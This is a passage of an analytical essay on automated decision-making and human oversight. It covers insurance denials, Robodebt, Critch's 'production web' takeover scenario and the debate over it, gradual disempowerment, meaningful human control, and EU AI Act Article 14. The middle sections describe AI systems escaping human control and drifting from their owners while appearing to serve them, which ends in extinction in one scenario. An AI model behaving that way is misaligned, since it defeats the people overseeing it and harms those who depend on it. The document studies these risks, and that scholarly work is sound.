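Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica reported that a member of Congress, in a letter to the company, cited a figure of about 80% for how often certain other denials, those of requests to approve treatment in advance, are overturned. If both figures applied to wrongful PxDx denials, appeals would correct four in every 100. The number corrected could be higher, because patients with a strong case are more likely to appeal and because resubmitting a claim with a corrected code is easier than appealing.

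Appeals can also correct individual cases without changing the system. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard Australian welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an averaged income could not prove a debt, but the Robodebt scheme continued for two more years. The government did not contest his rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most people with similar debt letters never heard of them.

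A law can grant a right of appeal against a decision that software made alone, so the right does not depend on having a nominal reviewer. Wilson and colleagues point out that some European data-protection rights apply only when a decision rests solely on automated processing, so adding a person may take rights away. It may also discourage people from using the rights they keep. A patient who believes that a doctor has considered her claim probably has less reason to challenge the result than one who knows that a computer failed to match two codes.

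## Whether failed checking could end in lost control of the economy

The Australian government abandoned Robodebt, and patients have sued Cigna. In both cases the internal check seems to have failed, but people outside the organisation could still object. Premise 5 is that people could lose this outside correction too, once they depend on automated systems for most of what they need. No economy has reached that point, so the argument rests on scenarios, comparisons with oil states and older industries, and smaller breakdowns that show how hard such dependence is to undo.

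### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described the production web in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The scenario begins with technology companies selling "management assistants" that read a firm's accounts, messages and workflows and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff and even settle some disputes, so they automate most of their own jobs, and firms that hold back from doing so fall behind.

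The most automated firms then start to trade mainly with one another because they negotiate and settle deals faster. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join up with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they supply all their own needs, which no factory today comes close to doing. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all of their workers, who leave with generous payments.

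Goods become cheap and plentiful. Regulators try to audit the firms but find no records they can follow, because the firms now pay each other in digital currencies. Lawyers can't show that anyone has suffered, because competition law is mainly about harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. The firms still have boards, but the directors can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content.

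Eventually everyone agrees that the firms are pursuing something other than human welfare. By then people rely on them for basic needs, and the firms' facilities are well defended. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells the story several times with different details. Engineers may lose their jobs before managers do, or banks may automate themselves instead of being bypassed. One version takes little more than a year. The ending is always the same, and he calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step. In his example, a group is walking to a restaurant, and if something distracts one member, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Similarly, switching off one firm's software would achieve little if a rival took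 over its customers.

In the version with automated banks, some people ask their governments to shut the web down. The governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them, so they leave the web running. By then, countries with strict rules have either relaxed them or fallen behind.

The early stages of the story are easier to believe than the last. Firms do buy software that saves managers' time, and a firm that answers in a second may well prefer suppliers that do the same. But in the last stage firms exhaust the drinking water, so they must have stopped responding to their customers, their owners and the law, and the story includes little about how this happens.

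### What three later accounts add

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They place the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", which covers harm from technology for which no single group is mainly responsible. Their real-world example is the flash crash of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. Critch and Russell credit people with reversing the damage. The regulators' own investigation found that the fall stopped in large part because a futures exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Someone had to build that pause in advance, which is harder to do for an economy than for an exchange.

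They also revise the firms' goals. In 2021 each firm was roughly "maximizing production", a strange goal for an owner. In the revised story the firms pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human executives. This is more plausible because nobody has to give a machine an odd instruction. The ending is also less certain. In the best case people shut the web down and live through decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine.

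Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending about 70%, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. A café sells you coffee because you have money, and you have money mainly because somebody needs your work. If AI does the work instead, that reason disappears. The deliberate controls weaken too, since a strike, for example, has no force against an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

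On this account, people could lose control of the economy without a catastrophe or a sealed-off web of firms. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or even grow richer while losing their say over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain necessities. Relative disempowerment is more relevant to automated production and allocation, because cheap goods could keep people from noticing it.

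*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists "erosion of control" as one of three ways in which people could lose control of AI, alongside AI agents on the loose and AI that rapidly improves AI. It also considers competition between states, which have no authority above them and so protect themselves by staying strong. Enough AI agents running on enough chips could rival a skilled workforce, so a government that might otherwise restrain its firms has its own reason not to. This makes the two-firm game harder to escape, because the regulator that was supposed to impose the charge is playing a similar game against other countries.

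### Why would a firm stop serving its owners?

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), challenged Critch's story in an online discussion soon after it appeared. He argued that a firm whose software served its owners would also automate, trade quickly and grow, but would then give the proceeds to the owners to spend as they liked. If the chief executive were a program that served the board, he saw no reason why it wouldn't explain to the directors where things were heading. And if water or food ran short, such firms would work as hard to supply it as they did to build factories. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story must already be failing to do what their owners want. That would be an ordinary alignment failure, and competition between firms would not be its main cause.

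Critch replied that the board gives up its own checks. At first the automated chief executive meets the directors regularly, and they correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the chief executive to act without consulting them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all boards to keep the meetings, but they never agree on a common limit to delegation, and competition law may discourage them from trying.

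Part of the disagreement is about whether errors compound. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding a figure close to 1 up to 1. Suppose that each of the heat-pump maker's 20,000 daily decisions preserves 99.99% of what the owners want. If the shortfalls compound, only about 14% is left at the end of the first day. If they don't, the owners lose 0.01% and will probably never notice. An inflated forecast compounds because it alters the orders, the schedule and then the next forecast, whereas a bad order for screws doesn't affect the next one.

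Christiano was not persuaded. He said that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He also thought that looking after people costs too little to decide who wins. If everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one owner reinvests 95%, he estimated that her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his case, and she ends up nearly 7,000 times richer than she started.

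Carl Shulman, another researcher, added that a few powerful governments could force a slowdown, and would surely want to if honest AI advisers told them that everyone, including themselves, was about to die. Critch answered that each step might be too small to get those governments to meet. For example, a subculture within one country could put efficiency ahead of human values, make the country slightly more productive, and push its rivals to copy it.

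Christiano and Critch did not settle why neglecting people would be such an advantage. Christiano asked for a concrete example of two rival countries whose industries cooperate better than their governments do. An American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with a Chinese one would lose money, so competition ought to eliminate it. Critch suggested that automated firms would be better at finding deals that suit both sides, but this doesn't explain why their owners would get less.

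They also did not settle how much work a check takes. Another participant thought this might be the real disagreement. If one team can bring the system back into line in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned to begin with, and the boards are giving up easy protection under pressure from rivals. If the job takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. Verification cost, which is central to the model by Catalini and colleagues, therefore matters here too.

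Christiano seems right that, at the end of the story, firms that people can still redirect would not use up the oxygen. But his objection helps less in the middle of the story, because a board that has stopped checking cannot tell a program that serves it from one that only appears to. The governments in Shulman's argument have a similar problem, since they need to know that their advisers are honest.

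Critch's confidence in the outcome is a personal judgement. In 2021 he gave at least a 10% chance that a race between cultures would lead to extinction this century. Kulveit and colleagues quote him in 2024 giving a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI and then go extinct.

### What makes stopping expensive

A loss of control is reversible if people can stop or redirect the system and are willing to accept the consequences for everyone relying on it. Physically stopping the system may be easier than accepting those consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it relatively easy for one state to sabotage another's AI project, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres.

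That price can rise faster than the evidence of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the heat-pump maker could return to human planning for $200,000 in the first year, while its old planners still work there. Hidden faults cost it $50,000 a year at that point, so going back would save at least $250,000 over the next five years and pay for itself, but nobody has noticed the faults. By the tenth year everybody knows about them and they cost $1 million a year, but going back would cost $6 million and save only $5 million over the next five years. The firm therefore doesn't go back, and it could be right not to, even if it regrets its original choice.

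Lost skills are one reason taking back control gets harder over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning a trade as soon as they believe AI will take it over, which may be well before it can. How quickly a skill can be rebuilt then depends on how many experts remain to teach it. Suppose a country needs 1,000 planners, training takes three years, and each expert can train two people at a time, so the number triples every three years. If 100 experts remain, the country has 900 after six years, but if only 10 remain, it has 90 after six years and 810 after twelve. Training manuals and simulators would speed up the recovery, and so might AI tutors, if the country still trusted them.

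Even a firm with skilled people may be unable to work manually. The heat-pump maker has far too few people to check all its decisions, let alone make them by hand. When criminals encrypted the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, in March 2019, staff ran production lines manually with pen and paper. The BBC reported that some long-retired workers came back to help. The company survived at a cost of about £45 million. This is encouraging, but those retired workers had once run the plant without the software, and a factory that had always been automated would have no such workers to call back.

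Supply chains make it harder to stop one firm without stopping others. If a government shuts down an automated steel supplier, the firms that buy from it stop too, and so do their customers. Firms that use the same software can also fail together. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and most were working again within about ten days.

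That failure was easy to notice because the screens went blue. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that when similar AI agents fail, the failure can look like agreement. If three independent checkers each miss one bad order in ten, all three will miss only one in 1,000. If the three are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss the same one in ten, and the supervisor will see three approvals for a bad order. A wholesaler, a manufacturer and a bank that all used this model could confirm one another's mistake.

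People who earn income from the automated system have less reason to stop it. Critch and Russell compare a future AI industry to oil and tobacco companies, which people built and then found very hard to regulate. Governments that depend on the system's revenue may also be reluctant to shut it down. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue rather than by taxes on their citizens' work, and so have less need of their citizens' consent. If automated firms supplied 70% of a government's revenue, a government that shut them down would lose that money just when millions of people needed help.

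Redistribution would not remove this dependence. A government could replace lost wages by taxing the firms and paying every citizen an income. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then rely on the state for their living instead, while the state would no longer rely on their work.

Norway is an exception to the pattern in the oil-state comparison, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Revenue that doesn't depend on citizens may therefore do the most harm where institutions are already weak. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that Norway still needs people to staff its ministries, courts and police, and that AI could take over much of this work too.

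This evidence makes premise 5 plausible as a claim about rising costs but does not prove that the loss of control would be permanent. Norsk Hydro and the companies that CrowdStrike disrupted recovered because people with the right skills were still available and nobody gained from leaving the systems broken. Recovery would be harder if those skills had been lost or if people earned revenue from leaving the problem in place. Dependence on that income looks like the hardest kind to reverse, since more training would not reduce it.

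### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three steps: inventing an AI method, building products with it, and people changing how they work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factory owners needed around forty years to get most of the benefit from electric motors, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and work around them. Firms and regulators move even more slowly where mistakes can kill. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Critch's firms would take several decades to replace their workers, not a few years, and there would be time for accidents, lawsuits and new laws before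 they finished.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, just as industrial machines took over much of the lifting and left people to operate them. In their view, oversight can include auditing a system, restricting what it has access to and fitting automatic cut-offs, and doesn't require somebody to watch every output. Firms have a commercial reason to use these controls, because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

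The electricity grid also supports them, because it shows that dependence alone is not a loss of control. People can't do without the grid, and its software runs without routine approval, yet regulators and engineers still set the limits it works within. If control meant being able to stop a system without serious harm, people would have lost control of the grid long ago. Premise 5 depends instead on whether people can still change a system's rules while it keeps running. We learn little about this from the production web, because its characters consider only whether to shut everything down.

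This is a serious objection, but the grid is an easy case. Its software solves a problem that people wrote down, and an engineer can change one limit and predict the effect. A purchasing agent built on a language model has no such limits to edit, and its owner may not know which of its behaviors to change.

Slow adoption is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people can lose their skills while regulators are learning. And some handovers can happen quickly because they need no new buildings. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became much thinner in little more than a year. The company could have given many more people the title of "reviewer" without catching more errors.

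### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection to gradual scenarios. He accepts that AI could be very disruptive, but thinks writers such as Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people would respond. In their accounts, each change makes the next one worse, and society slides towards disaster with little opposition. Earlier technological upheavals provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s.

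Resistance to AI has already started. Jedlička cites the 2023 strike in which Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI, as well as hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union protects workers more strongly, and China's ruling party controls companies more tightly, so one region might limit what another allows.

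Jedlička mainly proposes that the expectation of powerful AI may change society before the technology arrives. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who fear a collapse withdraw their money and so cause one. Fear of AI could instead prevent what people fear. If enough voters and officials act as though a dangerous threshold were near, they might block the systems that would have crossed it. He calls such a change a "social singularity".

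His criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether the state, the economy and culture could correct one another, and give reasons to doubt it. Companies can use their profits to lobby, as the tobacco industry did, and a government with automated surveillance and police might stop a protest before it grew. He mostly disagrees with these reasons without refuting them.

The historical evidence is also mixed on whether resistance works. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The farm labourers may have had more lasting success, since the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whom he cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. But both groups had some leverage because their employers still needed them for other work, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing that leverage.

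Some of Jedlička's own mechanisms support premise 5. He describes how early choices become hard to undo, as when Britain fixed the width of its railway tracks by law in 1846. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and incomes depend on the AI industry and who defend it against those it has displaced. A shutdown would then divide the public, much as in Critch's version with the civil war. He accepts that a revolt might fail and strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before anyone rebelled. His paper makes a smooth decline seem less likely but gives no reason to think the conflict would end with people back in control.

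### What each side should expect to see

Both sides can explain much of what is happening now, including fast adoption in some firms, growing prosperity and public anger. Other observations would be better evidence for deciding between them.

Narayanan and Kapoor should expect firms that cut back on human checks of automated work to lose money through errors, then either restore the checks or shrink. Critch should expect these firms to gain customers and keep them, even after a few expensive mistakes. Nobody seems to have compared similar firms over several years to find out which happens.

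The amount of control work should also differ, but job counts alone could mislead. If the number of people overseeing AI doubled while the share of planted errors they caught fell from 60% to 10%, job statistics would support Narayanan and Kapoor even though the error tests supported their opponents. Researchers would need both figures from the same workplaces.

Firms could measure reversibility by switching a system off for a day and seeing how much work they can still do. If a firm managed 80% of its normal output during the shutdown in its first year of using the system but only 20% in its fifth, its dependence would be growing, as premise 5 predicts. A steady figure would count against the premise, at least for that firm. Firms could also test redirection by changing a rule, such as putting hospitals ahead of wholesalers, and checking whether deliveries follow the new rule.

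Wages are a poor guide to which view is right, because rising pay fits both. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model, based on work by economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. Two other measures are more informative. One is the share of national income that goes to workers, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. The other is the share of automated firms' sales that goes to other automated firms. That share would have to approach 100% in a production web, whereas firms that depend on human customers have a reason to keep pleasing them.

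Finally, countries will probably regulate AI in different ways, as Jedlička expects. If those that insist on human control keep their rules and stay reasonably prosperous, the race Critch describes is weaker than he thinks. If they relax the rules one after another because business is moving abroad, it is at least as strong as he thinks. Finding out would take years, and a country that waited might by then have few people left who could run things without the software.

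## What meaningful human control requires

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of systems that nobody watches closely, as engineers do with the electricity grid. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as control. One answer, meaningful human control, comes from a debate about weapons. It requires a system that responds to human reasons and a person who understands the system and can fairly be held responsible for it.

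### The origin of the phrase

In March 2013 the British government promised in Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. But its defence ministry's 2011 guidance had described letting a drone fire based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step", and argued that this could be legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase the group coined. The people planning an attack would need enough information about the target and its surroundings, an operator would have to start the attack deliberately, and both the planners and the operator would be accountable for the outcome.

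Article 36 (2016) bases the demand for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantial sense.

Researchers have since applied the idea to self-driving cars, surgical robots and hiring software, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats it as a key concept for AI in general.

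### Harm that nobody answers for

The idea also addresses an older problem, which Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People blame whoever had control. If you burn down your house with a normal candle, they blame you, because you could predict what it would do. They blame the manufacturer if the candle was faulty and exploded, because you couldn't have predicted that.

A machine that learns while it works breaks this pattern. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust to traffic, and one of them strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

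Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up such machines, and that supervising them was often either impossible in principle or too expensive. Where the obstacle is expense, the responsibility gap seems smaller than he suggests. The heat-pump maker would need 250 supervisors to check every decision carefully. If it chooses not to hire them, others can blame it for that choice, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings.

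Compensating someone is also easier than assigning blame, because a law can make a firm pay for harm without proof that anyone was at fault. The executive would get his money, but nobody would have learned who should have acted differently.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for such control. It starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a person in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside. His own mind keeps him indoors, but it does not respond to a reason he recognises.

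The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Good results do not prove that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. To find out whether a system tracks something, we have to ask what it would do if that thing changed, and if only something irrelevant changed.

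A purchasing agent might order the right number of compressors for a year only because sales were steady. It tracks demand only if its orders would change when demand changed but not when somebody loaded the sales file twice. It must also track what people want done about the facts. If the owner decides hospitals without heating should come first, the deliveries should change.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Everyone may be acting in good faith, but no one meets both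 requirements, so there is a responsibility gap.

A person can be responsible for harm because of a choice they made long before it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a manager who gives an agent a company credit card without testing how it handles bad data may be responsible for an order the agent places while she is asleep.

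### Four properties to design for

Neither condition tells an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned them into four more practical properties, which might look like this at the heat-pump maker:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| The system has explicit moral limits as well as technical ones, and stays within them | The software never sells pumps that the firm has reserved for hospitals without heating |
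| People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities | "Urgent" means the same to the supervisor and in the delivery software, and she knows that the software cannot spot a duplicated file |
| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | Whoever answers for an order can cancel it, and has the time and information to judge it |
| The system's actions are linked to decisions by people who know they are responsible | The log connects each order to the purchasing rule behind it and to the manager who chose that rule |

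The third property implies that people should have no more authority than ability, and no more responsibility than authority. Each of the heat-pump maker's supervisors can properly check about 80 decisions a day, so giving one of them the power to cancel all 20,000 does not make it fair to blame her for every bad one.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary for meaningful control, but do not claim that they are sufficient. Each property is also a matter of degree.

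### A supervisor who signs everything

Suppose a supervisor at the heat-pump maker must sign every purchase order, and she signs them all without understanding the forecasts behind them. She is in the loop, but she would have signed an order for 30 or 3,000 compressors as readily as one for 300, so her reasons make no difference to what the firm buys.

She also fails the tracing condition because she does not understand the system, though she may well know that others will blame her. Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone.

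The firm could still be under meaningful control if somebody else met the conditions, such as an engineer who understood the purchasing software and accepted responsibility for it. But the engineers and the owner may all assume that the supervisor catches bad orders. Her signature then does some harm, because it gives everyone else a reason to think that the orders are being properly checked.

Having a person in the loop is therefore not enough. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* reports that critics in the weapons debate also thought that requiring only an operator somewhere in the chain of decisions was too loose.

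### A plant with no supervisor

Now suppose the firm removes its supervisors and has an experienced engineer set limits. She knows from tests that the forecasting software cannot recognise a duplicated file, so she adds a rule that whenever a forecast rises by more than 20%, the software must compare it with customers' deposits at the bank. If the deposits have not risen too, the old forecast stands. Every Friday she examines a sample of the week's decisions and revises the limits, and she accepts that she will answer for the results.

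When somebody loads the sales file twice, the forecast jumps from 600 to 900 but deposits stay flat, so the software orders no extra compressors. If demand had really risen by half, deposits would have risen too, and the software would have placed the order. A cruder rule that blocked every large increase would also have prevented the mistake, but it would not have tracked demand.

This plant appears to meet both conditions, although nobody approves or watches any of its decisions. On this account, meaningful human control does not require a person in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that somebody must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they do not conclude that present-day autonomous weapons are acceptable, because they think such weapons would fail the tracking condition on a battlefield, where a machine has to tell a civilian from a fighter.

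The Friday revisions are essential. Baum and Laux regard a limit that nobody can revisit during the system's life as part of its design, not as human involvement.

Article 36 takes a stricter view. In a 2013 paper, the group points out that somebody will always set some parameters for an autonomous weapon, but calls this "clearly not sufficient" by itself. In a later paper, it explains that a person has less control when a machine operates for longer or over a larger area, because circumstances change after the person has judged them. The heat-pump maker makes 140,000 decisions between one Friday and the next. If a cold spell leaves three hospitals without heating on a Saturday, deliveries will follow the old limits for most of a week.

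The two positions are easier to reconcile in a factory than in a war, because a firm can return surplus screws and correct many other mistakes later, but nobody can reverse a killing. Limits set in advance are probably enough for most purchasing. It is less clear that they are enough for deciding which hospital has to wait.

### Ten firms and one supplier

Finally, suppose ten firms are all as well run as this plant. Each makes 600 pumps a month, and all buy compressors from one supplier, which makes 6,000 a month. Each firm's engineer has added a sensible rule that if the supplier's delivery times lengthen, the software orders an extra month's stock as a reserve.

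A storm delays one shipment by a week. Each of the ten systems responds by ordering 1,200 compressors instead of 600, so the supplier receives orders for 12,000. It fills them in the order they arrive. Five firms get 1,200 each and the other five get none. That month 3,000 compressors sit in storerooms while 3,000 pumps go unbuilt, although the supplier made enough for everyone.

Each firm's software tracked its engineer's reasons, and each engineer understood her own system and accepted responsibility for it, so inspecting the firms one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. But together the ten systems produced a shortage nobody wanted. They fail the tracing condition as a group because no one at the firms both understood how the rules would combine and felt responsible for the result. They also fail to track the obvious reason to send compressors to firms that will use them. People can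 control each system without controlling what the systems do together, which is also why Critch's production web is hard to stop.

Human buyers hoard too, so automation may not be the cause of a shortage like this. But it could make one more likely, because a human buyer might have called the supplier and learned that the delay would last only a week.

The supplier could bring the whole arrangement under control by rationing compressors according to each firm's recent use. Every firm would then get 600, and the extra orders would do no harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Both solutions need someone with authority over the shared environment. A supplier has that authority over its own stock, but in a market with hundreds of suppliers, perhaps only a government would have it.

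### Whether the idea is too vague

Critics have called the idea of meaningful human control vague from the start. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked at what point human control stops being meaningful. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) describes the concept as relatively vague and contested in the legal domain. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase, which left it unclear what humans were supposed to control. The same problem arises in a factory, where controlling each order is far more demanding than controlling the purchasing rules.

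Article 36 replies that "appropriate" or "effective" control would be just as vague until somebody defined it, and that "meaningful" marks a threshold governments still have to negotiate. This is a fair defence of the term as a slogan for opening negotiations, but it gives engineers little help.

Tracking and tracing are more precise, though they depend on which reasons are "relevant" and how much responsiveness is enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that people must decide this case by case. A firm can at least make its own claim testable. It might promise that, after it puts hospitals first, at least 95 of the next 100 pumps that both a hospital and a wholesaler want will go to the hospital. The threshold of 95 is still a judgement, and a less scrupulous firm could test only the reasons its system already follows.

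### Whose reasons count

The people affected by a system often disagree. Suppose the heat-pump maker has 300 pumps and orders for 500. The owner wants to supply the wholesaler who pays most, a hospital wants its heating back, and the workers do not want to work Saturday to make up the shortfall. No delivery plan can satisfy them all.

The definition of tracking requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, so they could be those of the owner, a programmer or a legislator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the uncomfortable result that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. Their example is a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what she wants, and she is plainly to blame.

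They reply that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good. Whose reasons are relevant is a separate moral and political question, and sometimes the law has already settled it. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority, not one driver's interpretation of them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also consult the people affected when setting a system's moral limits.

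It seems right to keep the two questions apart, since otherwise nobody could say that a tyrant controls his army. But separating them makes "meaningful human control" less reassuring than it sounds. If a handful of owners directed an automated economy entirely for their own benefit, that economy might pass both tests even though everyone else had lost their say.

### Responsibility spread across suppliers

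The heat-pump maker might buy its forecasting software from one company and its language model from another, and hire a consultancy to connect them. After the agent orders surplus compressors, the forecasting company can say the customer supplied a bad file. The model's developer can say the agent ordered correctly for the forecast it received, and the consultancy can say it built what the contract specified. Philosophers call this difficulty in assigning responsibility the problem of many hands. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a "problem of many things", because interactions between machines also obscure who decided what.

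One proposed remedy is to record the human decisions behind a system's actions, so that an investigator can trace a result back to the people responsible. This helps establish who decided what, but an investigator with a complete log could still find that no one understood how the decisions combined.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assign duties to both the users and the designers of a system. A pilot should check, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will let her do what she ought to do, and the designers should not make such checks unduly difficult. By the same reasoning, the heat-pump maker should refuse software that it has no way to test.

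The engineer can't understand every part in detail, and she doesn't need to. Matthias points out that nobody can read off what a neural network has learned, so people have to test it. She can discover that the linked system accepts duplicated files even if she doesn't know how the language model works. But her knowledge goes out of date whenever a supplier changes something. If each of the three suppliers updates its software once a month, she faces a new combination about every ten days.

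### Control when nobody can step in

Another weakness of the plant with no supervisor is that nobody is there to stop it if its limits turn out to be wrong. Many people would say that a machine nobody can stop is out of control, however well its designers understood it.

The 2018 account allows this because, as *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains, control in this theory depends mainly on how far a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons. Controllers need not operate the system directly. Tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, but they can do this beforehand by setting good limits. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for somebody who is prepared to monitor a system and in a position to intervene. A plant could therefore be under meaningful human control, in the 2018 sense, while it has no overseer.

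Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues close most of this loophole with their third property, which requires that people can influence the system throughout its operation and bring it back within its limits. Article 36 similarly says that a system that runs for a long time may need some way for people to intervene in time. The plant would fail these stricter tests until it had an engineer on call who could stop orders and deliveries.

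How much a firm needs someone who can step in depends on how much harm can build up before anyone can act. A cap of $100,000 on each week's purchases would limit the financial damage even if nobody intervened. But it would not limit how long a hospital goes without heating, so the firm would still need someone who could step in on deliveries.

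## Rules and designs meant to keep oversight effective

The heat-pump maker can decide for itself whether anyone can stop its deliveries, but the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already enforce similar but less specific requirements.

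Premise 4 is that people tend to miss failures even when they have a formal duty to check. A duty could fail because it demands too little, it covers too few systems, or nobody can tell when a firm has broken it.

### What Article 14 requires

The oversight rules are in Article 14 of the Act. They mainly bind the provider, the firm that develops a system or has it developed, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee it must be able to:

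- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

The list covers seeing, judging and acting reasonably well. A screen that showed only daily totals would probably not meet its requirements, and neither would a stop button that made a robot drop whatever it was holding.

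Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors overseers must catch or the time they must spend on a case. It requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves firms to decide much of the detail. It is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the police and border authorities can be exempt. Separate confirmation may work better than having two people check together. In Skitka's experiment, pairs who sat together made as many errors as people working alone.

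Under the Act, the firm that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign competent people to oversee it (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). These people don't have to approve each decision. Baum and Laux read Article 14 as a duty to have someone on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene.

### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list as exhaustive. The list covers specific uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment and essential services.

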